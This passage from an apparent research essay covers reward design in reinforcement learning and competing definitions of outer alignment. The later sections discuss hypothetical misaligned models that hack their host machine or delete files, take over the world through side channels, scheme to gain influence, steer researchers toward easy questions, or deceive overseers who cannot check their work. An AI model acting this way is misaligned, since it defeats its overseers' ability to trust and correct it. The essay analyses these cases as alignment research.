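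| Behaviour | Return with the constant | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Balances, 0.05 units from the centre on average | 499 | −1.04 |
| Balances while drifting at 0.2 units per second | 479 | −21 |
| Drops the pole after about 10 steps | 10 | −0.03 |

As in the corridors, the constant matters because the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Knox notes that the constant wouldn't change the optimal policies if all possible runs from a given state had the same length. The Control Suite avoids this problem because its episodes continue after the pole falls.

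Choosing the size of a penalty is just as hard when outcomes are uncertain. Knox recommends calculating the risk at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected reward. With the earlier scores of 10 for a successful trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Lowering that threshold to one trip in a million would require a crash penalty of about 10 million. Knox also warns that some training programs clip large rewards. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 would undo the correction and raise the threshold to one trip in two.

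### Tuning the reward by trial and error

In practice, designers rarely work out such numbers in advance. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it and adjust the numbers. This risks fitting the reward to one training program. A reward that leaves several policies nearly tied can look fine because that program happens to produce a good one.

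To test this, Booth and colleagues used the simulated task with hunger and thirst that Knox also describes. The agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for the task gives one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

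They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the true score. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, gave a correlation of 0.11. With one reward function, the agent was fed for an average of between 2 and 10 of the 200 steps when the discount factor was 0.99, and between 43 and 51 steps when it was 0.8.

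These scores cover the whole of training, so a low score can mean slow learning or a bad final policy. Changing the discount factor can also change which policies are optimal, but changing the learning rate can't, so at least the effect of the learning rate comes from the training program.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour each to train the best agent they could for this task. The group ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the experts added rewards for intermediate steps.

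Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, Booth and colleagues count 15 (68%) as having overfitted, meaning that an earlier attempt did clearly better than the submitted reward with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert's discarded reward kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one. Most cases may be much milder, since the threshold for "clearly better" was 4 steps out of 200. The comparison also did not account for the algorithm and settings that the expert had chosen.

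The more serious mistake was in the rewards themselves, 53% of which failed in the hardest layout. Most experts (83%) had scored each condition by how good it seemed on its own. One expert gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on every step. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time.

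Booth and colleagues studied only one small task, which they chose because its true score is known. In most real tasks, the designer has no such score to check against, so similar mistakes would be harder to notice.

### Ranking the objectives

A designer who doesn't want to trade one objective against another can rank them lexicographically, so that the secondary objective only breaks ties in the main one. The agent first finds the policies with the highest return $J_1$, then picks one of these with the highest secondary score $J_2$. In the building with two three-step corridors, a secondary objective of keeping the vase whole makes the robot go left every time, with no loss of return.

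A weighted sum $J_1+wJ_2$ gives the same result in a finite problem if the weight is small enough. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in $J_1$ between the best deterministic policies and the next best, and let $B$ be the largest difference in $J_2$ between any two policies. It is then enough that

$$w<\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

because no gain in the secondary score can then make up for a loss in the main one. Suppose the left route has four steps, the right route has three, and $J_2$ is minus the chance of breaking the vase. Then $\Delta$ is again 0.081 and $B$ is 1. Any weight below 0.081 reproduces the ranking.

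The ranking also gives the wrong answer in this building. A difference of one square makes going right slightly better for the main objective, so the robot breaks the vase every time, and the secondary objective has no effect however valuable the vase is. Exact ties are also easily broken in training, because programs only estimate returns. If the estimates for two equal routes differ by 0.001, a strict ranking favors one of them because of that error.

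In cartpole, the distance penalty must have a very small weight to put survival first. With a weight of 0.1, a cart that holds the centre and drops the pole at step 490 scores about 489, more than the 479 for a drifting cart that never drops it. The designer has to reduce the weight to below 0.002 so that no reduction in the distance penalty over 500 steps outweighs one lost step. At that weight, drifting loses only 0.08% of the return, which imperfect training could easily miss. Even this weight is too large to rule out rare failures, since a policy that drops the pole one step early in one episode out of 1,000 loses only 0.001 reward per episode on average.

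One way round the problem is to allow some slack. The agent finds the best return for the main objective, then maximises the secondary score among all policies whose return is within, say, 10% of the best. In the building with four steps on the left and three on the right, 10% slack is just enough for the robot to go left every time.

Ranking the vase first has the opposite weakness. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally breaking a vase in each corridor, it never leaves the start.

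### Setting limits instead of weights

Allowing slack on one objective while maximising another is a form of constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one return while keeping other quantities within stated limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use it to specify behaviour for characters in video games. The designer defines an event, such as standing in lava, and states how often it may happen:

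$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{rate}_k(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for every event } k$$

To require a behaviour, the designer limits how often the agent fails to do it. For example, "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time".

Roy and colleagues tested how hard the same job is with penalties by training agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

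| Requirements | Weight combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the main task |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well on the main task |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | None met all three requirements and did well on the main task |

Their constrained method adjusts the weights during training, much like the trained version of the worst-case search. After each batch of experience, the program updates the weight $\lambda_k$ on each event by

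$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\text{rate}_k-d_k)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, so the penalty grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks once it is under it.

This worked for each of the five behaviours tested when the limits were applied one at a time. With all five at once, the agent met every limit but failed the main task entirely. It settled on a trivial behaviour and could not start moving towards the goal without breaking some of the limits.

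Roy and colleagues solved this by making success another limit, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Agents trained this way met all the limits and reached the goal. They learned even faster when the weight on the success limit also applied to the main reward, which gives credit for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. The same method worked with four limits in a larger game world, after up to 50 million steps of training.

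Training also fails when a limit is impossible to meet. When an agent was required never to touch the ground, the weight on that limit kept growing until training collapsed. Rescaling all the weights, including the main reward's, so that they always sum to 1 prevented this.

The results favour limits, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Each agent in the penalty searches trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five limits trained for 10 million and had the extra success requirement. A better search over penalties might also have found more good combinations.

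Limiting what a policy may do still leaves ties among the policies that meet the limit. Suppose the designer of a cartpole controller requires the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre on at least 99% of steps. This rules out drifting at 0.2 units per second, which puts the cart outside that range for about three quarters of the episode. But a cart that drifts at 0.04 units per second stays within range for the full 10 seconds and earns the same reward as one that holds the centre.

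When a limit conflicts with the reward, the optimal policy uses up the whole allowance. If the vase is on the shorter route and the robot may break it in at most 1% of episodes, the optimal policy breaks it in exactly 1%. A limit on the average rate also doesn't restrict how the events are spread out. An agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava could avoid it for 99 episodes and spend the whole of the hundredth in it.

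### Tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express

Some unwanted policies survive every choice of numbers. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such rewards are called Markov rewards. The designer begins with a set of acceptable policies, a list of deterministic policies that would all be fine. A reward can realise this set in either of two senses:

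- Equal realisation: every acceptable policy has the highest return, and every other deterministic policy has a lower one.
- Range realisation: every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ among themselves.

Both fail in the following example. A robot travels along two stretches of a busy hallway and can keep left or right on each. Either side is fine as long as the robot doesn't switch, because switching confuses people coming the other way. The acceptable policies are therefore left-left and right-right. The state records only where the robot is.

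The return is the reward for the chosen side on the first stretch plus the discounted reward for the chosen side on the second. Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies counts each of the four possible rewards once, and so does adding up the returns of the two unacceptable ones:

$$J(LL)+J(RR)=J(LR)+J(RL)$$

No Markov reward can make left-left and right-right the only optimal policies, because if both have the highest return, the other two policies must have it as well. A Markov reward also cannot give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because the two pairs must have the same total return. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and another in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

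Now suppose the designer objects only to keeping right on both stretches. If the other three policies all have the highest return, the equation makes right-right optimal too, so equal realisation is impossible. Range realisation is easy to achieve with no discounting and a reward of 1 for each stretch on the left, which gives returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, with right-right last. But only left-left is then optimal, even though the designer had no objection to the two mixed policies.

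Adding information to the state solves the problem in both cases. If the state records which side the robot took on the first stretch, a reward of 1 for taking the same side on the second stretch realises the original set. Abel and colleagues note that making rewards depend on history makes learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action, and solves a linear program for a reward that ranks the acceptable ones higher. They ran it on random sets of policies in small random environments, and in nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Range realisation was possible more often than equal realisation, and both became rarer as the acceptable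 policies differed more from one another.

In one test, Abel and colleagues wanted an agent to be extremely careful near a fire on a slippery grid. They listed two acceptable policies, and a standard learning algorithm soon found one of them using the calculated reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's final policy was close to an acceptable one but didn't match it. Few designers could use this method on a large problem, because it requires a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies.

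### Treating the reward as uncertain

The remedies so far require the designer to know what the reward leaves out. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design for cases where the designer doesn't. The agent treats the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true reward $r^*$ and assumes that the designer chose $\tilde r$ because it led to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

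$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto\exp\bigl(\beta\,J_{r^*}(\tilde\pi)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in that environment, $J_{r^*}$ is that behaviour's return under the true reward, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer tested the corridor robot in a building without vases. The robot considers it equally likely that the penalty for breaking a vase is 0 or 0.5. Its behaviour in the test building would have been equally good either way, so the test leaves both possibilities at 50%. In a new building, the left route takes four steps, and the right route takes three but breaks a vase. Going right is worth 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 on average and going left is worth 0.729, so the robot goes left, although the written reward favours going right.

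This depends on what the robot considers possible. If it thinks breaking a vase is as likely to be good as bad, the effects cancel and it goes right, unless it plans for the worst case. But a robot that plans for the worst case will stay at the start if an unfamiliar rug lies across each corridor and stepping on it might reduce its reward by 1. And if the robot's list of possible rewards has no entry for vases, it can't be uncertain about them.

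Booth and colleagues' user study is some evidence for the approach. Of the 30 experts, 25 wrote rewards that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that also worked when they were in opposite corners. For at least 11 people, the reward was a good guide to their intentions only in easy layouts, as inverse reward design assumes. Five people's rewards failed even in easy layouts, so an agent that trusted those designers' tests would have learned something false. Booth and colleagues report that He and Dragan developed a related tool in 2021, which finds environments where the current reward leads to bad behaviour so that the designer can correct the reward.

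Side-effect penalties instead discourage change in general. One kind subtracts reward when the agent makes some states impossible to reach again. A broken vase can't be restored, so breaking it incurs the penalty even if the designer never thought of vases. In the building with the shorter right-hand route, the penalty for breaking the vase has to exceed 0.081 to make the robot go left.

It is hard to choose what the agent should compare the world with. If it compares the world with the starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing, it may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with a vase on a conveyor belt. An agent that earns reward for rescuing the vase can collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if it had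 done nothing. They proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to put the vase back.

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried another kind of penalty in SafeLife, a game full of easily disrupted patterns. They penalised actions that changed the agent's ability to earn a different, randomly generated reward. The agents still completed their tasks and caused fewer side effects. But such penalties can also block changes the designer wants, since many useful tasks involve irreversible actions.

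### Changing the training conditions

If two policies behave identically in every training episode, the designer can leave the reward alone and add episodes in which they behave differently. In the CoinRun game, this meant moving the coin. In cartpole, a policy that drifts right would lose reward if some episodes started with the cart 1.5 units to the right.

Ordinary training maximises the average return, so rare episodes count for little. Minimax regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied in 2025, concentrates on the worst level instead:

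$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\ell}\ \bigl(J^*_\ell-J_\ell(\pi)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is a level and the bracket is the policy's regret there. A mouse that always runs to the usual corner then does badly even if only one level in 1,000 has the cheese elsewhere, because its regret on that level counts in full. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax optimum can't pursue the wrong goal in this way, although the training programs they tested didn't always find such a policy.

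The guarantee covers only levels that the program can generate. If the designer's level editor always puts the cheese in the corner, the search will never find a level with the cheese elsewhere. The objective can also create new ties. Suppose two levels look identical to the agent, but one requires a left turn and the other a right turn. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5 on both. Any policy that does this and has a regret of 0.5 or less on every other level has the same worst case, so the objective no longer rewards doing better on the other levels.

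Training in several environments can also mean that no suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues prove that a set of acceptable policies may have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues found that racing networks coped better with unfamiliar tracks when the reward for speed was reduced. A designer can also change what the agent observes, and the same researchers got neural networks to generalise by giving them fewer inputs. An agent that can't see colour, for example, can't learn to head for red things instead of doors. But removing an input also rules out any good policy that needs it. A cartpole controller that can't observe the cart's position or speed can't correct a drift.

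### Which remedy suits which tie

The table pairs the sources of ties with the remedies that address them most directly.

| Source of the tie | Remedy | Cost or way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores something the designer can measure | Add a term, or limit how often it happens | A badly chosen weight can reverse the ranking, and the agent may use up the whole allowance |
| A cap or threshold gives full marks too early | Reward further improvement inside the threshold | Small differences have little effect on training |
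| The reward ignores delay | Discount, or subtract a little for each step | Can favour haste over care, or an early end to the episode |
| Some states never come up from the usual start | Vary the starting states | Covers only the states the designer includes |
| Two goals lead to the same behaviour in training | Add levels that separate them, or train on levels with high regret | The level generator has to be able to produce them |
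| Acceptable behaviour depends on what happened earlier | Record the relevant history in the state | Makes the problem larger and learning slower |
| The reward omits something nobody thought of | Treat the reward as uncertain, or penalise side effects | Can make the agent too cautious to do its job |
| The designer doesn't mind which policy wins | None needed | An extra term could bring in a preference nobody wants |

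## Deciding whether a reward function is outer aligned

A designer repairing a reward function needs to know when to stop. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the term "outer alignment", later acknowledged that its definition doesn't specify what counts as agreement between the objective and the goal. If the objective had to equal the intended goal, apart from a scale factor and a constant, he thinks almost nothing would qualify. An objective could instead count as aligned if training on it with a particular method produces a well-behaved system, but the result would then depend on the method as much as on the objective.

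### Some, all or nearly all

In January 2020 Hubinger proposed calling a loss function (a score to minimise rather than maximise) "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned. This test requires neither an exact match nor a training method. Hubinger counts a model as aligned if it is at least trying to do what people want, even if it makes honest mistakes. In November 2020 he added that the models should be optimal in the limit of perfect training and infinite data. Finnveden's essay *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes and builds on the January definition.

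Call a policy acceptable if the designer would be content with it. If $A$ is the set of acceptable policies and $\Pi^*$ is the optimal set, Hubinger's test is

$$\Pi^*\subseteq A$$

Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022) treats outer alignment as a matter of data quality. The training data should favour aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour. A reader objected that many policies reach the same training loss, some good and some bad, so it was unclear what the data would have to favour. Hilton replied with a more exact version: some aligned policy must get a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. In symbols, there must be a policy $\pi$ in $A$ with

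$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{for every }\pi'\notin A$$

The two tests are equivalent whenever an optimal policy exists and both use the same distribution of situations. Suppose every optimal policy is acceptable, and pick one of them. Any unacceptable policy isn't optimal, so it scores lower than the one picked, and Hilton's condition holds. Now suppose Hilton's condition holds but some optimal policy is unacceptable. The acceptable policy in Hilton's condition would then have to score higher than an optimal one, which is impossible.

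Hubinger's and Hilton's tests can disagree when no optimal policy exists. Suppose a car can drive at any speed below 100 but not at 100 itself, its reward is its speed, and the designer wants it to stay below 50. No speed is optimal, because a slightly higher one always scores more. The reward passes Hubinger's test because there is no optimal policy that could go against what the designer wants, but it fails Hilton's. This can't happen in problems with finitely many states and actions.

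The more important disagreement is about which situations $J$ averages over. Hilton uses the training distribution, whereas Hubinger's "infinite data" includes the situations the system meets after training.

A weaker test is whether some aligned policy is optimal. A commenter on Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) preferred this test, thinking it practically impossible to find an objective whose optimal policies are all aligned. If an aligned policy is optimal, the designer can leave the objective alone and work on the training data. But the test is very easy to pass. A reward of 0 on every step makes every policy optimal, so it passes as long as any acceptable policy exists, even though it gives the agent nothing to learn from. Passing means only that good behaviour is compatible with maximising the reward, and training still has to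 produce that behaviour.

A stronger test covers near-optimal policies, which are what training usually produces. Let

$$\delta=J^*-\sup_{\pi\notin A}J(\pi)$$

be the gap between the best possible return and the highest return that unacceptable policies can reach or approach. If $\delta$ is positive, every policy that falls short of the maximum by less than $\delta$ is acceptable. A reward can pass the "all" test with a gap of zero, as it does when the vase stands in the longer of two corridors and the designer can't accept even a tiny chance of breaking it.

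Unhackability is stricter in a different way, because it compares all pairs of policies and not just those near the top.

### The cartpole reward and two designers

CartPole-v1 gives a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps, or ten seconds. Suppose one designer wants the pole to stay up for those ten seconds and doesn't care where the cart goes, as long as it stays on the track. A second designer also wants the cart's average distance from the centre to be less than 0.5 units.

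For the first designer, the optimal policies are the acceptable ones. The parked, drifting and rocking carts all do what this designer asked for. The one exception is a policy that loses the pole on step 500, which also earns the maximum reward because the step on which the pole fails still earns 1. We assume this designer doesn't mind about the last fiftieth of a second.

For near-optimal policies, the verdict depends on which failures the first designer tolerates. A policy that drops the pole after ten steps in 1% of episodes has a return of 495.1, which is within 1% of the maximum. A designer who can't accept any falls would reject it. A designer who only needs the pole to stay up for eight seconds (400 steps) in nine episodes out of ten would accept every policy within 1% of the maximum. Such a policy loses at most 5 steps per episode on average, and an episode that ends before step 400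 loses at least 101, so at most about 5% of its episodes can be that short.

For the second designer, a cart that holds the centre is both acceptable and optimal, so the reward passes the "some" test. It fails the "all" test because a cart that drifts at 0.2 units per second also scores 500 but averages about 1 unit from the centre.

The second designer could switch to the earlier reward, which gives 1 per step minus a small penalty for distance from the centre. A cart that averages 0.5 units or more from the centre earns at most about 489.6, while one that averages 0.05 units earns about 499. The difference is nearly 2% of the maximum, so no policy within 1% of the best lets the cart average 0.5 units or more from the centre. The table assumes that both designers tolerate occasional falls in the same way.

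| Which policies must be acceptable | First designer, survival reward | Second designer, survival reward | Second designer, with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one optimal policy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every optimal policy | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Every policy within 1% of the maximum | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The survival reward is the same function in the first two columns. Calling it outer aligned without saying for whom would be meaningless.

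### Ofer's argument that nothing passes

Ofer, commenting on Hubinger's January definition, argued that no loss function can pass the "all" test. For any optimal model, there could be a second model that first hacks the operating system, or runs simulations in which conscious minds suffer, and then gives the same output as the first model for every input. The second model has the same loss, so it is also optimal, but nobody would call it aligned. For example, a cartpole program could delete the designer's files and then balance the pole for 500 steps.

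Ofer allowed for two exceptions. One is a loss function that no model performs optimally on, like the reward for the speeding car. The other is a loss that depends on more than the model's output, such as one that also penalizes the model's complexity.

Hubinger replied that he would include in the model's output every channel through which it can affect anything. He gave a similar answer in the comments on Wentworth's essay, where someone described a model that returns the correct, safe answer while its computation hacks the machine it runs on.

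Under the reply's wider definition of output, the two cartpole programs are different functions, since one of them outputs a set of deleted files. Both still score 500 and are optimal, because CartPole-v1's reward has no term for files. Widening the definition of output helps only if the objective also scores the extra output. Imitation, which was Hubinger's favourite candidate, might do this because the model has to reproduce what a person would do. If the match has to be exact on every channel, a model that deletes files fails unless the person would have deleted them too.

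Counting every channel can also give the model new ways to improve its score. Rohin Shah, the first author of the study with apples and shields, pointed out in the comments on Finnveden's essay that if a predictor can act through side channels, its optimal policy is to take over the world and then feed itself questions whose answers it already knows.

Finnveden would therefore leave side channels out of the definition and guard against them separately. Otherwise, any model with a powerful side channel would count as outer misaligned, even if the objective gave it no reason to use that channel. Shah also objected to this approach, because if the model can't do any harm through the only remaining channel, then a model that wants to kill everyone is as safe as any other, and calling the objective "aligned" adds nothing. He asked whether an image classifier would still be outer aligned if its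 training labels swapped cats and dogs. Finnveden answered that it would be aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy with the view that the question makes no sense.

Ofer's argument does show that the "all" test needs a stated class of policies. Hubinger accepted this when another reader raised it, and said that his own choice, the class of all functions, was "obviously too large". For cartpole, a natural class is the set of rules that take the four state variables and return a push to the left or right. Within that class, the survival reward passes the test for the first designer, and protecting the files is a computer security problem.

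No such class is available for a household robot or an agent with internet access, because the abilities they need for useful work also let them do harm. A robot that can carry a box, for example, can also break a vase. Ofer's argument is correct in these cases, and a reward for carrying the box fails the "all" test. But this doesn't make the harm likely. A policy that hacks the operating system for no extra reward only ties with one that doesn't, so the reward doesn't encourage hacking, and a model would need some other reason to do it.

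### Which data, and what "optimal" means

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised a problem with the phrase "infinite data". Any real system receives only finitely many inputs. A lookup table that stores the right answer to each one gets a perfect score, but it doesn't seem to be trying to do what anybody wants. If such tables count as unaligned, every objective has an unaligned optimal model, so no objective is outer aligned.

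Hubinger answered that the model must be optimal on every input it receives, in use as well as in training. What it would do with inputs it never receives doesn't matter. This resolves the objection if "aligned" describes behaviour, because a lookup table that meets the condition never does anything wrong, but not if "aligned" describes what the model is trying to do, as it does in Hubinger's own definition.

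The answer also makes the test hard to apply, since nobody knows in advance which inputs a system will receive. Hubinger conceded a further difficulty for reinforcement learning, where a reward function may not be well defined across the whole world. He thought the concept of outer alignment starts to break down in those cases.

Finnveden applied the test to systems that make predictions. Some people had argued that prediction fails it because an ideal predictor might include hidden schemers that answer correctly for a while to gain influence later. Finnveden replied that a schemer has to give a wrong answer at some point to gain anything, and a model that gives a wrong answer isn't optimal. If every question has exactly one best answer, an optimal model must always give it.

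Some questions have several optimal predictions because the prediction changes the outcome. Suppose customers believe a model's forecasts about their bank. If it predicts a collapse, they withdraw their money and the bank collapses, and if it predicts survival, the bank survives. Either forecast would be perfectly accurate. Finnveden concludes that one has to check all combinations of optimal predictions, whichever the training method would favour. With ten such banks there are 1,024 combinations, including one in which all ten collapse. A designer who would accept the collapse of any one bank, but not of all ten, would therefore have to conclude that the objective is not outer aligned.

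Finnveden also admits that the optimum is surprisingly annoying to define rigorously, because the definition needs a distribution of data as well as a loss function. This is easy for chess, since a program can check who won. It is harder for a language model trained on internet text, because people will type prompts that appear nowhere in that text, and somebody has to decide what the correct continuation would have been. One of Finnveden's proposals, which he himself calls contrived, is to imagine all the ways history could have gone since some past date, keep those that contain the same training text, and use the other text in those worlds as the standard.

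Shah dislikes the "at optimum" definition for this reason. He thinks choosing the distribution is especially hard, and that a sensible definition of optimal performance would depend on many details of the setup.

It matters a lot whether "optimal" refers to the loss on each answer or to the total loss. Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 to a model's loss, but leads the researchers to ask ten easy questions next, on each of which the model's loss is 0.3 lower than it would otherwise have been. Giving the wrong answer lowers the total loss by 2. An optimal model should therefore steer the researchers towards easy questions, and perhaps do worse things to the same end, if "optimal" means having the lowest total loss, but not if it means answering each question as well as possible.

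Finnveden prefers the second reading because it is closer to what supervised learning selects for. Each wrong answer changes the model to make that answer less likely, whatever questions come next. Shah tentatively agrees for plain gradient descent, but he thinks the opposite can happen if developers also adjust the training settings to get the lowest total loss.

### A failure under new conditions

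Much of the argument about outer alignment concerns failures that appear only after training. Suppose the earlier maze agent, which was rewarded for reaching doors that always happened to be red, learned to head for red things. In mazes with blue doors and red lamps, it would go to the lamps. The disagreement is over whether this is a failure of outer alignment.

Wentworth thinks the agent in the maze is an outer alignment failure. He considers a setup outer aligned if every system that does well in training also does well in use. If a badly behaved policy is optimal in training, then the training objective and the training mazes together give the highest score to a policy nobody wants, so outer alignment has failed. If the policy isn't optimal in training, then the optimiser has failed to find the best one. The agent in the maze is an example of the first case, because heading for red things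 was optimal in training. On this view, inner alignment matters only when optimisation is imperfect.

Hubinger disagrees because he applies the term to the reward function alone and considers every maze the agent will ever meet. Across all of them, an agent that goes to lamps earns less than one that goes to doors, so it isn't optimal. He therefore considers the reward outer aligned and the failure a robustness failure. If the agent contains a search process with its own objective, he also calls the failure an inner one. He never counts deception as an outer failure, because a deceptive model has to misbehave on some input and so isn't optimal on all of them.

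A second reward function, which gives 1 for reaching anything red, is a useful comparison with the reward for doors. The acceptable agents are those that go to the door in every maze, whatever the door's colour.

| Test | Reward for doors | Reward for red things |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy that is optimal in the training mazes is acceptable | Pass | Pass |
| Every policy that is optimal in the training mazes is acceptable | Fail | Fail |
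| Every policy that is optimal across training and later mazes is acceptable | Pass | Fail |

Wentworth and Hilton use the second row and Hubinger uses the third. Only Hubinger's version separates the two reward functions, which shows the designer what to repair. If the reward is for doors, adding mazes with blue doors to the training is enough, but if it is for red things, adding those mazes would make matters worse. The weakness of Hubinger's version is that the two functions give the same number on every step of training as long as all the doors are red and nothing else is. A training program that starts from the same random seed will then produce the same agent from either function, so passing Hubinger's test can't have made any difference to how the agent turned out.

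In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Ngo objected that training can never match the conditions of use exactly, so Wentworth's definition would make practically every failure after training an outer alignment failure. Wentworth answered that the conditions needn't match, but that designers need training procedures and architectures that can handle the kinds of change they care about.

Wentworth had his own objection to "infinite data". More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong distribution, and even data from both distributions leaves open how to mix them. His example was a medical scan that doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the patient has cancer, so the best guess depends on how common cancer is among patients with such scans. The maze has an equivalent. Suppose the agent has to turn left or right before it can see the door, and the door is on the left in 70%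 of training mazes but only 30% of later ones. If a fraction $w$ of all the mazes are training mazes, the door is on the left with probability

$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w$$

so turning left is optimal when $w$ is above one half and turning right is optimal when it is below. Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning is to use the mazes the agent will actually meet over its existence. That does give an answer, but it makes the optimal policy depend on how long people go on using the agent after training.

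Wentworth later added an update, which both sides can accept, saying that a system is aligned if the reward is right for the conditions of use, training generalises without error and optimisation is complete. If any one of these conditions fails, the result can be an agent that goes to lamps. Wentworth had counted the first two conditions as part of outer alignment, while Hubinger counts only the first.

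Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers several ways to draw the line, and the agent in the maze comes out differently depending on the one chosen:

- By behaviour, the failure is outer if the agent competently does something undesirable that the original reward function scores highly, and inner if the function gives it a low score. Going to a lamp is an inner failure under the reward for doors and an outer one under the reward for red things.
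- By cause, the failure is outer if better rewards in training would easily have prevented it. In mazes where only the doors are red, no change to the rewards can discourage going to red things without also discouraging going to doors. The failure is therefore inner, under either reward function.
- By what happens inside the agent, the failure is a misaligned goal only if the network represents redness internally and uses it to judge how good an outcome is. An agent with no such representation has no goal to be misaligned. If it has one, the question about better rewards applies again.
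- If the agent keeps learning while in use, the failure is outer if better feedback at that stage would have corrected it in time. A few unrewarded trips to lamps might be enough. If it takes 100,000 updates, Ngo sees no sharp line, but the agent's own resistance to change is then more to blame than the feedback.

Ngo recommends switching between these framings but mainly uses the goal framing. He warns that the behavioural framing becomes less clear when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it. For example, the maze's designer may never have decided whether a door painted on a wall counts as a door.

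*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding first which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This seems right for the maze, where everyone in the dispute agrees about what the agent does and how to fix it. The choice of definition matters when somebody claims that a reward is outer aligned. Under Hubinger's definition, that claim gives no assurance about the agent's behaviour in new conditions unless there is separate evidence that training generalises. Wentworth's definition includes that assurance, so it is harder to meet.

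Hubinger has since moved away from definitions in terms of optimal models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of preventing models from generalising in misaligned ways. The oversight problem is close to Hilton's concern about data quality. If people can't tell good work from bad, they will sometimes rate bad work higher, which rewards models for deceiving them. Hilton adds that such errors get worse as models become more capable.

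In November 2025, Hubinger thought this difficulty hadn't arrived yet, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports the same view from him and from Jan Leike, who says researchers are still working "on easy mode". Neither statement is about whether all optimal policies are acceptable, because several policies can tie for optimal even when the reward comes from perfectly competent overseers.

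### Whether a reward has to encode the goal

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the question of whether a reward function is outer aligned. He compares a loss function to a sculptor's chisel. The reward is used to change the network, one update at a time, until the network makes decisions in the right way. It doesn't have to describe the finished agent, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

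In the maze, the reward for red things is not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition, but while all the doors are red, it could easily train an agent that goes to doors. The reward for doors is outer aligned, but it could easily train an agent that goes to lamps. So outer alignment in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a good agent.

Turner also thinks that aiming for a perfect objective is harmful. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and trains an agent to care about a score that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The agent then has a reason to look for plans that get a high score without producing many diamonds, and the designer has to build a score that a very capable adversary can't exploit. Turner is 95% confident that any such score will be too high for some inputs. He would rather train an agent that cares about diamonds and uses estimates only as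 a means of getting them.

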